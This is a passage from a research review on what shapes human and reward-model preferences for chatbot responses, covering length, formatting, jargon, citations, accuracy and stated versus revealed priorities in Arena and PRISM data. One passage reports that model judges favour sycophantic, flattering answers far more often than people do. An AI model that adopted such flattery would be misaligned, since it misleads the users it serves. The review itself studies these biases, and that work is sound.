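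Reber and colleagues prove that this average is correct under two assumptions. First, the rewriting model's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the property. If it fixes typos only when adding the property, for example, the two rewritten versions will still differ in typos. Second, the unintended changes must change the score by the same amount whether or not the property is present. In a test of formality, a reward model that lowered scores for typos more in formal writing than in casual writing would violate this assumption.

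Double rewriting gave estimates near zero for the effect of an opening vowel however many typos the researchers inserted, while the other methods' errors grew with the number of typos. On several leading reward models, a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did. The researchers concluded that the "length bias" reported for reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. This does not show that people are indifferent to length, because the conclusion is only about reward models.

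### Padding, jargon and lists

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare reward models with people on five properties: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user or flattering them) and vagueness. For each property, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote its answers to increase the property, and then rewrote the results to reduce it. Three people judged every pair, and the researchers took the majority choice. The judges were crowdworkers who had passed a screening test for AI tasks, except in the vagueness test. There, the questions were about research on language processing, and the three judges were the researchers themselves, who knew which property they were studying.

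In this experiment, people chose the longer version in only 33.7% of the pairs that had a clear majority, while reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 47.5% for reward models. People were about evenly divided over sycophancy, while model judges (language models asked directly which response is better) chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time. The exception was structure, where reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and people did so about as often.

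The result for length seems to contradict Wu and Aji, whose crowdworkers and experts both preferred longer answers. But the two experiments made answers longer in different ways. A 100-word answer written from scratch can make more points than a 50-word one. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, which encourages padding. In their example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a winding one that mentions "cardiovascular system functionality" and "cortisol levels". A reader who rejects it may be objecting to the jargon. Together, the experiments suggest that people like answers that tell them more and dislike padding. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that quality ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem.

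Associations in existing labels can mislead about what raters like, as the results for jargon show. In the experiment, where the researchers tried to vary jargon alone, people rejected it about four times in five. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, that response was labelled as the preferred one 54.4% of the time. Jargon in the training data may have come with expert detail that raters valued. The experiment may also exaggerate people's dislike of jargon, because the instruction was to write for "a technically proficient audience" while the questions and judges were general.

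The evidence that people reward a surface feature is strongest for structure, and it comes from both the experiment and the training data. When only one response in a training pair was a list, the list was the preferred response 65.5% of the time. This may not be a bias, since guidelines such as NVIDIA's call for readable formatting.

Across the five properties, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat this as a measure of how badly the models are calibrated, but part of it must be noise in the human choices. They measured agreement among people by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, leaving out ties and three-way splits. Three people who guessed at random between two answers would score 75% on this measure, or about 71% if they were equally likely to call a tie. Agreement was 71.9% for length and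 74.1% for sycophancy, so people agreed on these pairs about as much as they would have by guessing. Even a reward model that had learned people's preferences well could not be expected to match such a majority closely. Agreement was higher for jargon (77.3%), structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%), so disagreement between models and people is better evidence of poor calibration for those properties.

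The overall preference against padded answers is still fairly reliable, because it rests on 89 pairs and is well away from an even split. But people didn't agree on which of the longer answers should lose. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on a French website, notes that earlier findings on length and errors vary with whether the judge is a person, a model judge or a reward model. The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues is a clear example, and it means that a reward model's higher scores for longer answers are poor evidence that people prefer them.

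### What rewriting cannot fix

Later tests of rewriting cast some doubt on the first assumption behind the double-rewriting method. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a model judge gave ordinary rewrites a quality score of 9.38 out of 10 when the task was to add a feature and 7.97 when it was to remove one. If removing a feature produces more or different mistakes than adding it, the two rewritten versions will differ in those mistakes as well as in the feature.

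Rewriting also tends to make text sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers. The models changed the expressed certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One paraphrase of a radiology report turned a possible explanation for a finding into a definite one.

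Double rewriting can control for a shift in certainty if the shift happens only in the first rewrite, because both versions then share it. Belem and colleagues found roughly that pattern in scientific text, but in medical text the shifts accumulated. One Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In that case, a version rewritten twice might sound more confident than one rewritten once.

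Reber and colleagues' full method partly guards against such a drift. It starts with some responses that have the property and some that lack it, so the twice-rewritten version has the property in some pairs and lacks it in others. If the two kinds of original are equally common, a constant drift cancels out. Bharadwaj and colleagues always increased the property first and then reduced it, so the plainer version in each of their pairs had been rewritten once more than the other. If the extra rewrite made it sound more certain, some of the apparent dislike of padding and jargon could be a preference for confident responses. Nobody has measured this effect, but it is probably too small to explain why people rejected jargon in four out of five pairs.

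Rewriting responses cannot settle what it means to change length alone, because a longer answer has to contain something more, whether new facts, examples, repetition or polite filler. People may reasonably like some of these additions and dislike others. Reber and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that the wording of the instruction determines which property the experiment changes. If one experiment adds padding and another adds examples, both can be described as tests of length and reach opposite results without either being wrong. Accuracy poses a similar problem, since a false statement about coffee and a wrong date may matter very differently to the same reader.

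Rewriting a text can also change how raters judge qualities that the rewrite did not target. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), researchers had language models improve scientific texts and asked people to compare the results with the human originals. Raters preferred the models' versions most strongly for clarity and excitement, but also slightly for authenticity, which the instructions had not mentioned. Some of these raters had expressed generally negative attitudes towards writing by language models. Their choices did not match those attitudes, although a person can dislike machine writing in general and still find a particular machine-edited text clearer.

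## Regressions on large collections of votes

Experimenters who rewrite responses usually have only a few hundred texts. Public voting sites collect far more judgments, from people who wrote the requests themselves, but nobody holds any property of the responses constant. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models picked at random, and then votes for one, declares a tie or rejects both. Analysts later separate the effects of the properties with a choice model, an equation for the probability that a voter picks one response over another, given how the two differ. The analysts never asked these voters what they value.

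### Arena's style control

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving one score to each model instead of one to each response. A model can therefore climb the ranking by writing long, neatly formatted answers. To correct for this, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a method called style control. (LMSYS is the research group that published Arena's early analyses.) The method adds four features to the formula: length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that model A's response wins becomes

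P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

where β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, each z is the difference between the responses on one feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature. To calculate z, LMSYS divides the difference by the sum of the two values and then rescales the result so that the weights are comparable. Before rescaling, responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 and responses of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. Fitting the strengths and weights together gives an estimate of how the models would rank if their responses had the same length and formatting.

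Length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text had weights of 0.031 or less. Between equally strong models, an answer that led by one unit in length would win 56% of votes, and one that led by one unit in lists would win 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the weight on lists then included some of the effect of length. The weight on length can likewise include the effect of a property left out of the formula.

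With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leading model stayed first. On a subset of hard requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

Style control is still part of the site's method, according to Arena's *FAQ*. In a later version, Arena also controlled for the number of emoji and the tone of the response, which a language model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative responses did so 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked the models to make fun of them. If so, those responses won because they did what the user wanted, and their tone was part of the content.

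The main weakness of style control is that it includes no measure of whether a particular response was correct. The model strengths account for some models being better than others on average, but most of the variation in accuracy is among answers from the same model. In the later Arena data that *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* analyses, differences between models account for only 9% of the variance in accuracy scores. If a model's longer answers are also its more accurate ones, the weight on length will include some of the reward for accuracy. LMSYS acknowledged that a step-by-step explanation can cause this problem by making an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

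### Adding errors to the regression

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to include accuracy. They took about 5,200 pairs of responses from Arena conversations released in 2023 and had GPT-4-Turbo assess each response on 28 properties, such as friendliness, richness of information, and the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. They measured a 29th property, length, by counting words. For each property, they recorded only which response did better, then estimated how much doing better on that property raised a response's chance of winning.

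A response with fewer severe errors than the other had a 63% chance of winning if the two were otherwise equal. The chance was 52% for fewer moderate errors and 49% for fewer minor errors, which is no advantage. Voters also liked responses that supported their opinions and disliked responses that admitted a model's limits.

Li and colleagues concluded that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo, which favoured the response with fewer severe errors 76% of the time when it acted as the judge. But GPT-4-Turbo had also marked the errors. It was unlikely to penalise errors it could not detect, while voters may have reacted to errors it missed. The comparison therefore makes GPT-4-Turbo look more sensitive to errors than it would if they had been marked independently. On requests that called for knowledge, voters favoured the absence of severe errors more than any other property.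 The estimates may also understate the influence of rare properties, because the method pulls all weights towards zero, as the Lasso regression of Hosking and colleagues did.

A regression on 29 properties chosen in advance also can't reveal any others. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues (2025) instead trained a sparse autoencoder to discover the properties. This small neural network breaks the difference between two responses into a limited number of features, which they then described in words. Across seven datasets, a few such features accounted for most of what could be predicted about the labels. Some preferences depended on where the labels came from. Reddit users rewarded jokes and informality, for example, while raters in two other datasets penalised them. The method is better suited to finding overlooked style preferences than to measuring how much raters value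 accuracy, because it doesn't check facts and may barely distinguish a correct date from a false one.

### Accuracy and style in one model

*The Value of Personalization* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas) scores the accuracy of every response in a much larger sample. It estimates a choice model from 115,396 English-language Arena votes, cast in mid-2024 and mid-2025 on responses from 105 language models, and tests the choice model's predictions on another 12,921 votes.

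The language model GLM 5.2 read each request and response and scored the response's accuracy from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore style, length and helpfulness. A score of 10 means that every checkable claim is correct and any code would run, while 6 or 7 allows a minor error or an unsupported claim. One response that scored 5 gave the correct dates of China's college entrance examination for two years, but also gave a general rule that contradicted those dates.

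The researchers also measured thirteen features of style: length, numbered lists, bulleted lists, headers, bold text, tables, emoji, links, ease of reading, positive tone, negative tone, assertive wording and tentative wording. In simplified form, the value of a response to a voter is

V = style + model − a × L(s)

The first term adds up the voter's tastes for the thirteen features, and the second covers anything else that makes a model's responses more or less popular. L(s) is the loss from having an accuracy score of s instead of 10, and a, which averages 1, is the weight the voter gives to accuracy. If the voter does not reject both responses, the probability of choosing A over B follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with V_A and V_B as the scores, measured in logits.

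The researchers estimated each of the ten steps on the 0 to 10 accuracy scale separately, rather than assuming that every point is worth the same. They required only that a lower score never be better. The model can therefore fit voters who penalise only serious errors.

Judged accuracy had the largest effect of any property, mainly because of the penalty for low scores. For a voter with average tastes, dropping from 10 to 7 lowers a response's log-odds of winning by 0.29, so a response that scored 10 beats an otherwise similar one that scored 7 only 57% of the time. Dropping from 7 to 3 lowers the log-odds by about 1.0, so the response that scored 7 wins 73% of the time.

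Length had the largest average effect of any style feature. A response one standard deviation longer gained 0.39 logits and won 60% of the time. Adding a table gave a win rate of 54%, while lists, headers and bold text had small average effects, as in Arena's own analysis. Assertive wording lowered a response's score by an average of 0.05 logits and tentative wording by 0.10, compared with responses that had neither. The lack of an average advantage for assertive wording fits poorly with the experiments in which confident answers seemed more accurate, although labelling tone with a language model is a cruder method than deliberately changing the wording.

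### How much length makes up for an error

Together, the coefficients give an estimate of how often a longer but less accurate response would beat a perfect one. If the longer response scored 7, its advantage is 0.39 − 0.29 = 0.10 logits, and it wins about 52% of the time. If it scored 3, it is behind by 0.91 logits and wins about 29% of the time.

| Accuracy score | Loss compared with a score of 10 (logits) | Wins against a perfect response of the same length | Wins if it is also one standard deviation longer |
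|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 47% | 56% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 43% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 38% | 47% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 32% | 41% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 21% | 29% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5% | 8% |

Fradkin, Si and Zervas measured length as the logarithm of the number of tokens, and the middle 80% of responses ranged from 81 to 1,700 tokens. If the logarithms are normally distributed, a response one standard deviation longer is about 3.3 times as long. Doubling the length would add about 0.23 logits, for a win rate of 56%, which is nearly enough to offset a drop in accuracy from 10 to 8.

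The table shows how accuracy can matter most while style still decides many votes. About 69% of the responses scored 7 or higher. When both responses in a pair are in that range, accuracy can separate them by at most 0.29 logits, less than the effect of one standard deviation of length. These voters resemble the rater in the earlier example who puts accuracy first, except that they also seem to give little weight to small errors.

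Comparing the spread of the two effects leads to the same conclusion. Given how often each score occurs, the losses from inaccuracy have a standard deviation of about 0.8 logits for an average voter, twice the 0.39 for length. But among responses that scored 7 or higher, it is only about 0.1. Accuracy has the larger effect because a minority of responses are badly wrong. As models make fewer serious errors, length and formatting will decide a growing share of votes even if people's tastes stay the same.

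The raw votes support this account. Fradkin, Si and Zervas grouped the scores into low (0–3), middle (4–6) and high (7–10). In about two-thirds of the votes that ended in a win or a tie, both responses were in the same group. When they were in different groups, the higher-group response won 64% of the time, counting ties as half a win. So even a fairly large difference in judged accuracy often didn't decide the vote.

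### Differences among voters and requests

The average voter in these calculations may not resemble many actual voters. The estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight depends on assuming that nobody prefers less accurate answers. Without that assumption, the model fits about as well, and 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. A third version, which divides users into three groups, predicts the held-out votes better than either. In this version, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it more than five times the average. If this version is right, a minority of voters accounts for most of the measured effect of accuracy.

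But these groups may not be fixed types of people. The researchers treated each vote as independent and did not track individuals, so the same person could belong to one group when checking a calculation and another when glancing at two poems. A voter may also react strongly to an error in a subject they know but miss a similar error in one they don't.

The effects of accuracy and length also varied with the request. Accuracy affected votes less on requests where the winning answers tended to be long and heavily formatted. A shift of one standard deviation towards such requests multiplied the effect of errors by 0.58, which reduced a perfect response's win rate over one that scored 7 from 57% to 54%. On another kind of request, the longer response's win rate rose from 60% to 66%.

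Small average effects can also hide strong but opposite tastes. The average voter slightly prefers a response with a table, but an estimated 42% prefer one without, and 46% dislike emoji. Voters agree more about length, with only 9% preferring shorter responses.

To estimate how much such differences matter, Fradkin, Si and Zervas simulated 100 users and turned each one's strongest style preferences into instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the choice model, each user would prefer the customised response to an ordinary one 68% of the time. Links, emoji, tables and length accounted for nearly all of the gain, and changes in accuracy for very little. Links alone accounted for 42%, although the choice model does not distinguish working links from broken ones. The result suggests that an assistant could win many more votes without becoming more accurate. It does not show that users would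 ignore better accuracy, because the instructions concerned only style and no real users judged the responses.

### Citations and perceived accuracy

Votes on models that search the web offer some evidence of how people use links. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 such votes and added features of the responses to the Bradley–Terry formula, much as LMSYS had. Responses with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209), as did longer ones (0.334).

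For about 800 conversations, the researchers then used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims attached to them. The coefficient was 0.285 for the number of supporting citations and 0.273 for the number of irrelevant ones. Voters apparently gave almost as much credit for a citation that did not support the claim as for one that did.

One would expect this if voters treat citations as a sign of reliability and seldom open them. But the evidence is correlational, and a response with more citations of either kind may also contain more claims, which voters could like regardless of the citations. Citing Wikipedia was associated with losing, while citing technology sites, community blogs and social media was associated with winning, so a preference for respectable sources does not fully explain the votes. In one case, the losing response to a question about sports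 news cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information.

People weigh accuracy much more heavily when researchers ask them to judge it and give them the means to do so. In *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment* (Kamoda, Asai and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers rated 1,200 answers to 300 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Forum users wrote half of the answers and ChatGPT wrote the other half. The crowdworkers rated how factual each answer was, whether it had too much or too little information, and whether it was too formal or too casual. They also rated each answer's overall acceptability from 0 to 3, and they had ten relevant web pages for checking facts.

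Kamoda and colleagues measured how far each answer fell short of the ideal on each aspect, on a scale from 0 to 1, and used regression to predict acceptability:

acceptability = 3 − 2.048 × (factual shortfall) − 0.739 × (information shortfall) − 0.335 × (formality shortfall)

So an answer that a rater considered completely inaccurate lost about two of the three available points, and an answer with far too little or far too much information lost about 0.7 points. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings of answers not used to fit it.

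These weights describe perceived accuracy. The same people rated the facts and the whole answer, so liking an answer overall, or the checklist itself, may have inflated the weight on factuality. The study is still evidence that people care about accuracy. Small improvements in accuracy had little value in the Arena votes, perhaps because voters do not mind small errors or do not notice them.

### Errors in the scores and the choice of voters

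GLM 5.2's accuracy scores also contain mistakes. Fradkin, Si and Zervas had a second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore a sample of responses, and the two models put 81% of responses in the same group. Agreement was good for high scores, but Claude kept only 46% of the middle-scoring responses in the middle group. As with the crowdworkers' mistaken error marks, these mistakes probably make the estimated effect of accuracy too small. They could also make the middle of the scale look flatter than it is, because some responses that scored 5 were quite accurate and others were badly wrong.

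A low score can reflect problems other than factual errors. A response could receive 0 or 1 for failing to address a factual question, and on creative requests GLM 5.2 judged consistency and whether the response followed the instructions. Some of the largest losses attributed to inaccuracy may therefore be penalties for not answering. That would agree with Hosking and colleagues, who found that refusals lowered overall scores more than factual errors did, and with Li and colleagues, who found that voters disliked responses that admitted limits.

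The choice model leaves out other good qualities, such as whether a response fits what the user wanted. Models with higher scores on standard tests remained more popular even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and the thirteen style features. A ten-point increase in a test index went with a win rate of about 53%. Voters seem to reward something about the better models that neither the accuracy score nor the style features capture, although the researchers treat this result as descriptive, not causal.

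Arena's voters also choose to visit the site and vote, so their tastes may differ from those of other users. But they are not alone in preferring longer responses. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a different system, in which registered users of a chat application occasionally compare two responses during a conversation. A response 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These users are hardly typical of the public either, since their median age is 31 and 89% have a college degree. Scale AI did not measure accuracy, so its data cannot show whether these users weigh errors as Arena's voters do.

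Even a representative group would produce noisy votes. When three experts judged 100 pairs from Search Arena, they agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. Miroyan and colleagues consider some disagreement natural, because only the person who wrote a request knows its purpose. An expert may notice a mistake that the user missed, but it may concern a point that doesn't matter to the user.

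### Whether length stands for information

Length may be a proxy for information in these votes, as it may be in NVIDIA's labels. The size of the length coefficient doesn't show whether it is, but comparisons between studies and between types of request offer some clues.

In Search Arena, the coefficient for length was 0.156 on requests for a simple fact, less than half its value across all requests. Extra text is less useful to someone who wants a date or a name than to someone who wants an analysis. If voters liked longer answers only for how they look, the type of request should matter less.

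Controlling for accuracy does not control for how much information a response contains. GLM 5.2 scored whether a response's claims were true and was told to disregard helpfulness, so a one-sentence answer to a medical question could score 10 while leaving out most of what the patient needs to know. In the choice model, any preference for more complete answers would therefore appear mainly as a preference for longer ones.

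The analysis by Li and colleagues comes closer to separating length from richness of information, because it included both. On requests for advice, voters most favoured richness of information, then length, then good formatting. Voters therefore still favoured length to some degree after the researchers accounted for information. But the researchers recorded only which response was richer, not by how much, so length may still have reflected how much richer the response was.

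Voters may also take length as a sign of quality, without reading closely enough to tell whether the extra text is useful. The credit they give to irrelevant citations suggests this, as does Scale AI's finding that its users tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but warns that some unmeasured property of the slower responses could explain the pattern. If people do make these associations, length and waiting time would affect votes through the same indirect path described earlier for a confident tone.

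Length most plausibly stands partly for useful information and partly for the appearance of it, in proportions that nobody has measured and that probably vary with the request. This makes style control harder to interpret. The correction does what LMSYS intended when a model's answers are longer because it repeats itself, but it also takes away some of the credit a model earned by including a worked example or a necessary warning. The regression applies the same deduction in both cases because it counts tokens regardless of what they contain.

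## Surveys matched to the same people's ratings

In a few studies, unlike on Arena, the same people first answer a survey about what matters to them and then judge responses. These studies give the most direct evidence of a gap between what people say they value and what drives their ratings, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure the attributes people named.

### The PRISM dataset

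Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about what they wanted from AI models. They recruited participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants wrote instructions for an AI model, described their own values, and used a slider to rate how much they agreed that it was important for a model to produce "factual and informative responses". The slider recorded a score from 0 to 100, which participants did not see. Similar items covered helpfulness, fluency, safety, diversity of viewpoints, creativity, fit with the participant's values, and personalisation.

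Most participants then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100, and continued with the model they had rated highest. Afterwards, they rated that model's first answer on each attribute except personalisation, then rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it. They also wrote comments on the conversation. PRISM therefore records a person's general priorities, perceptions of particular responses and reasons for particular choices, using the same attributes.

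Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines about what makes a good response, so participants had no rating instructions to break. The researchers prompted the models to keep answers to about 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings.

The reasons people gave for their choices correlated strongly with how well they thought the response had done, but only weakly with their stated priorities. Kirk and colleagues suggested several explanations for the weak correlation. Someone who cares about safety may never discuss a topic where it matters, or may find none of the four responses safe. People may also struggle to describe their preferences in the abstract, or say what they think researchers want to hear.

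### What the ratings rewarded

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 29,347 of the opening responses, rated by 1,396 participants. Among the participants' stated priorities, helpfulness had a mean importance of 89.6 and factuality 88.7, while fit with their own values came last at 54.2.

The researchers then measured twelve features of each response. They designed seven to match the surveyed attributes and chose five that the survey had not mentioned. They estimated the weights with a regression:

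rating = conversation + b₁X₁ + … + b₁₂X₁₂ + model + position + error

The conversation term is the general level of a participant's ratings in one conversation, so the weights come only from comparing responses to the same message. The model and position terms adjust for some models being more popular and for where a response appeared on the screen. Each weight is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature.

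| Attribute in the survey | Mean stated importance | What the text measure captures | Weight in the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | Similarity in meaning to the request | 3.69 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalised words | −0.51 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | Absence of cut-off endings, repetition and invented dialogue | 1.58 |
| Safety | 80.5 | Words of caution | 0.05 |
| Diversity | 76.0 | Phrases such as "some people argue" | 0.65 |
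| Creativity | 69.8 | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Values | 54.2 | Similarity to the participant's self-description | 0.83 |
| Not in the survey | – | Length | 5.56 |
| Not in the survey | – | Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Not in the survey | – | Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight. The other two features outside the survey, positive sentiment and phrases of praise or validation, had weights below 0.2. For comparison, a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation typically differed by 52 points.

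The median response had only 57 words, so an extra sentence may well have contained something the reader wanted. The weight on length is therefore weaker evidence that participants liked padding than it would be if responses had 1,000 words. Later in a conversation, participants also tended to favour the longer of two responses from the same model, so the weight on length does not arise only because some popular models write more.

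All twelve features together explain little of the variation in ratings within conversations. The model and position terms alone account for 19.5% of it, and adding the features raises this to 25.6%.

These results do not show that length outweighs accuracy, because nobody checked whether the responses were correct. The text measure for factuality counts numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, excluding the first word of each sentence. "Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919" contains three such items, and would still contain three if the year were wrongly given as 1819. A response full of invented names and dates would score higher than a correct explanation with few names or numbers. The measure also had almost no association with how factual participants thought a response was (a standardised coefficient of 0.01), so its slightly negative weight does not mean that they disliked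 facts.

Accuracy could still have affected the ratings without appearing in the table. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, where a language model judged accuracy directly, accuracy had the largest effect on choices. PRISM's requests also differ from Arena's. About 61% of PRISM conversations concerned values or controversial topics, where a response may contain little to check.

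### Whether people reward what they say they value

Average weights cannot show whether individuals describe themselves correctly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore tested whether people who give an attribute more importance also reward it more. They let the weight on each attribute vary from person to person:

weight for this person = b + g × S

S is the person's relative priority for the attribute. Most people rated factuality and helpfulness near the top of the scale, so the researchers took each person's score for an attribute, subtracted that person's average across the seven attributes, and divided by the standard deviation of that person's scores. Someone with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 10 who gives safety 95 has a relative priority of 1.5 for safety. If g is positive, people with a higher priority for an attribute reward it more.

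For the text measures, g averaged 0.09 across the seven attributes. If there were no relationship, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about 30% of the time (p = 0.30). But the result doesn't rule out a modest relationship, because the 95% confidence interval for g extends to 0.25, more than a quarter of the average weight on the seven text measures (0.89). In the one positive result, participants who gave helpfulness a higher score gave more weight to relevance, and this remained statistically significant after correction for testing seven attributes.

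The text measures may miss what people mean by words such as "safe" and "factual", so Chen, Zheng and Zhu also used other participants' perceptions. They randomly split the participants into two halves and calculated how safe, factual or helpful each model's responses had seemed to the first half, after removing the part of those perceptions that the raters' own priorities predicted. They then tested whether participants in the second half who placed a high priority on safety gave relatively higher ratings to models that the first half had found safe.

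They did, and the same held on average across the attributes. With all the measures in one regression, g averaged 0.85 for other people's perceptions (standard error 0.23) and 0.00 for the text measures. It averaged 0.33 for a measure that combined the twelve text features according to how well they predicted perceptions, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish clearly from either of the other two averages.

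People seem to reward the particular attributes they name, not just general quality. The two are hard to separate because a model that seemed factual usually seemed helpful and safe too, and the average correlation between attributes across the 21 models was 0.92. But when the researchers matched each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, the average relationship fell from 0.93 (its value without the other measures) to −0.06. When they removed the quality common to all the attributes, a smaller relationship of 0.29 remained. The evidence is weaker for factuality alone, where g was 0.71 with a standard error of 0.34. Even if hundreds of people perceive a model as factual, it may not be.

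This test compares people with one another. If every participant overstated the importance of factuality by the same amount, g would not change. The test therefore cannot show whether raters as a group care about factuality as much as they claim.

### Requests about length and reasons for choices

Participants brought up length in their open-ended comments even though the survey had left it out. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used keyword rules and found that 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed responses, and 7% for shorter ones. The true shares are probably higher, since a check by an independent coder suggested that the rules caught only about a fifth of such requests. One might expect more requests for longer responses, because the models had been told to write about 50 words. Still, at least some participants knew that they wanted longer responses.

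These requests also matched the ratings. Someone who had asked for shorter responses in one of five other conversations gave length about 1.2 points less weight than someone who had made no request about length, a substantial difference given the average weight of 5.56. When the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, the difference was 0.7 points. People's relative priorities across the seven attributes did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

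Requests made in the same conversation had no clear relationship with its ratings, which is surprising if the requests express a stable taste. Some people who complain that a response is too long may have just chosen the longest one. The comments also covered the whole conversation, while the ratings covered only the opening responses.

Participants' reasons for their choices closely followed their perceptions. When participants thought a response was one standard deviation better on an attribute, they rated that attribute as 0.55 standard deviations more important to their choice. The corresponding figure was 0.045 for the response's length relative to the others, and 0.031 for the text measure of the attribute. A participant who cites helpfulness has therefore usually found the response helpful, but almost nothing can be inferred from that reason about whether the response was long or contained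 a list.

The contrast probably exaggerates how well reasons reflect perceptions at the moment of choice. Participants reported both after the conversation, in nearly identical words, and people can give reasons for choices they never made. But when the researchers included perceptions of all seven attributes, each reason followed the perception of its own attribute much more closely than perceptions of the other six, so the answers did not just express general approval.

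Longer responses also seemed more factual and informative to participants, although the association was small (0.09). This is consistent with the indirect path from surface features to perceived accuracy. The evidence is weak, however, because longer responses may actually have contained more information and because participants reported their perceptions only of the responses they had chosen.

### Why the size of the gap depends on the measure

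Stated priorities are clearly related to ratings when the attributes of responses are measured by other people's perceptions. A researcher who used only the text measures would conclude that the priorities have little to do with the ratings. Of the four explanations for a mismatch, this result best fits the one in which the analyst and the rater understand an attribute differently. For example, a participant who values safety may want a response that gives no dangerous advice, while the text measure counts words such as "risk" and "caution".

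Measurement noise could also produce the pattern. The perceptions are averages over many people, but a count of cautious words in a 57-word response is a crude measure. Noise weakens a relationship even when the analyst and the rater mean the same thing. Chen, Zheng and Zhu acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these explanations, and suggest having independent people judge the responses for factual correctness and appropriate caution. Under either explanation, the weak relationship with the text measures is poor evidence that raters lack insight into their own choices.

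Unlike the relative priorities, the original importance scores helped predict how much weight participants gave to length, mainly because those who wanted AI to reflect their values rewarded length less. Nobody had predicted this, and it may not recur in other data.

Ranking can make the gap between what people say they value and what drives their preferences look larger. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) asked people what determines when they want AI to help them write. They ranked urgency first, although it had almost no relationship with their preferences. The effort a task required had the strongest relationship, with a correlation of 0.597, and people ranked it almost as high as urgency (an average rank of 2.18, compared with 2.06). They therefore overrated urgency more than they overlooked effort. They also mentioned urgency in 66% of their reflections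 after the task but in only 20.3% of the reasons they gave at the time, so a researcher who relied on the later reflections would find a larger gap.

### Predicting an individual's choices

A relationship that holds on average can do little to help predict what one person will choose. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried to predict which of two responses a participant would rate higher in a held-out conversation. A model that treated everyone alike was right 65.8% of the time. Adding stated priorities changed accuracy by between −0.23 and 0.02 percentage points, depending on the method. Adding comments from other conversations raised it by 0.13 points. Switching to a more flexible prediction method, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

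Participants' tastes differ, so uniform tastes do not explain this result. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person's ratings vary, the average weight on length was 0.23, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants prefer shorter responses, the same share as among Arena's voters.

Six conversations are too few to identify those people. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected even if people's tastes are stable. Hoffman could compare a judge's stated weights with weights estimated from 100 judgments, but PRISM has too few ratings per person for that. PRISM can show that, across many people, those who ask for shorter responses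 tend to put less weight on length, but it can't show whether a particular participant knows their own weight.

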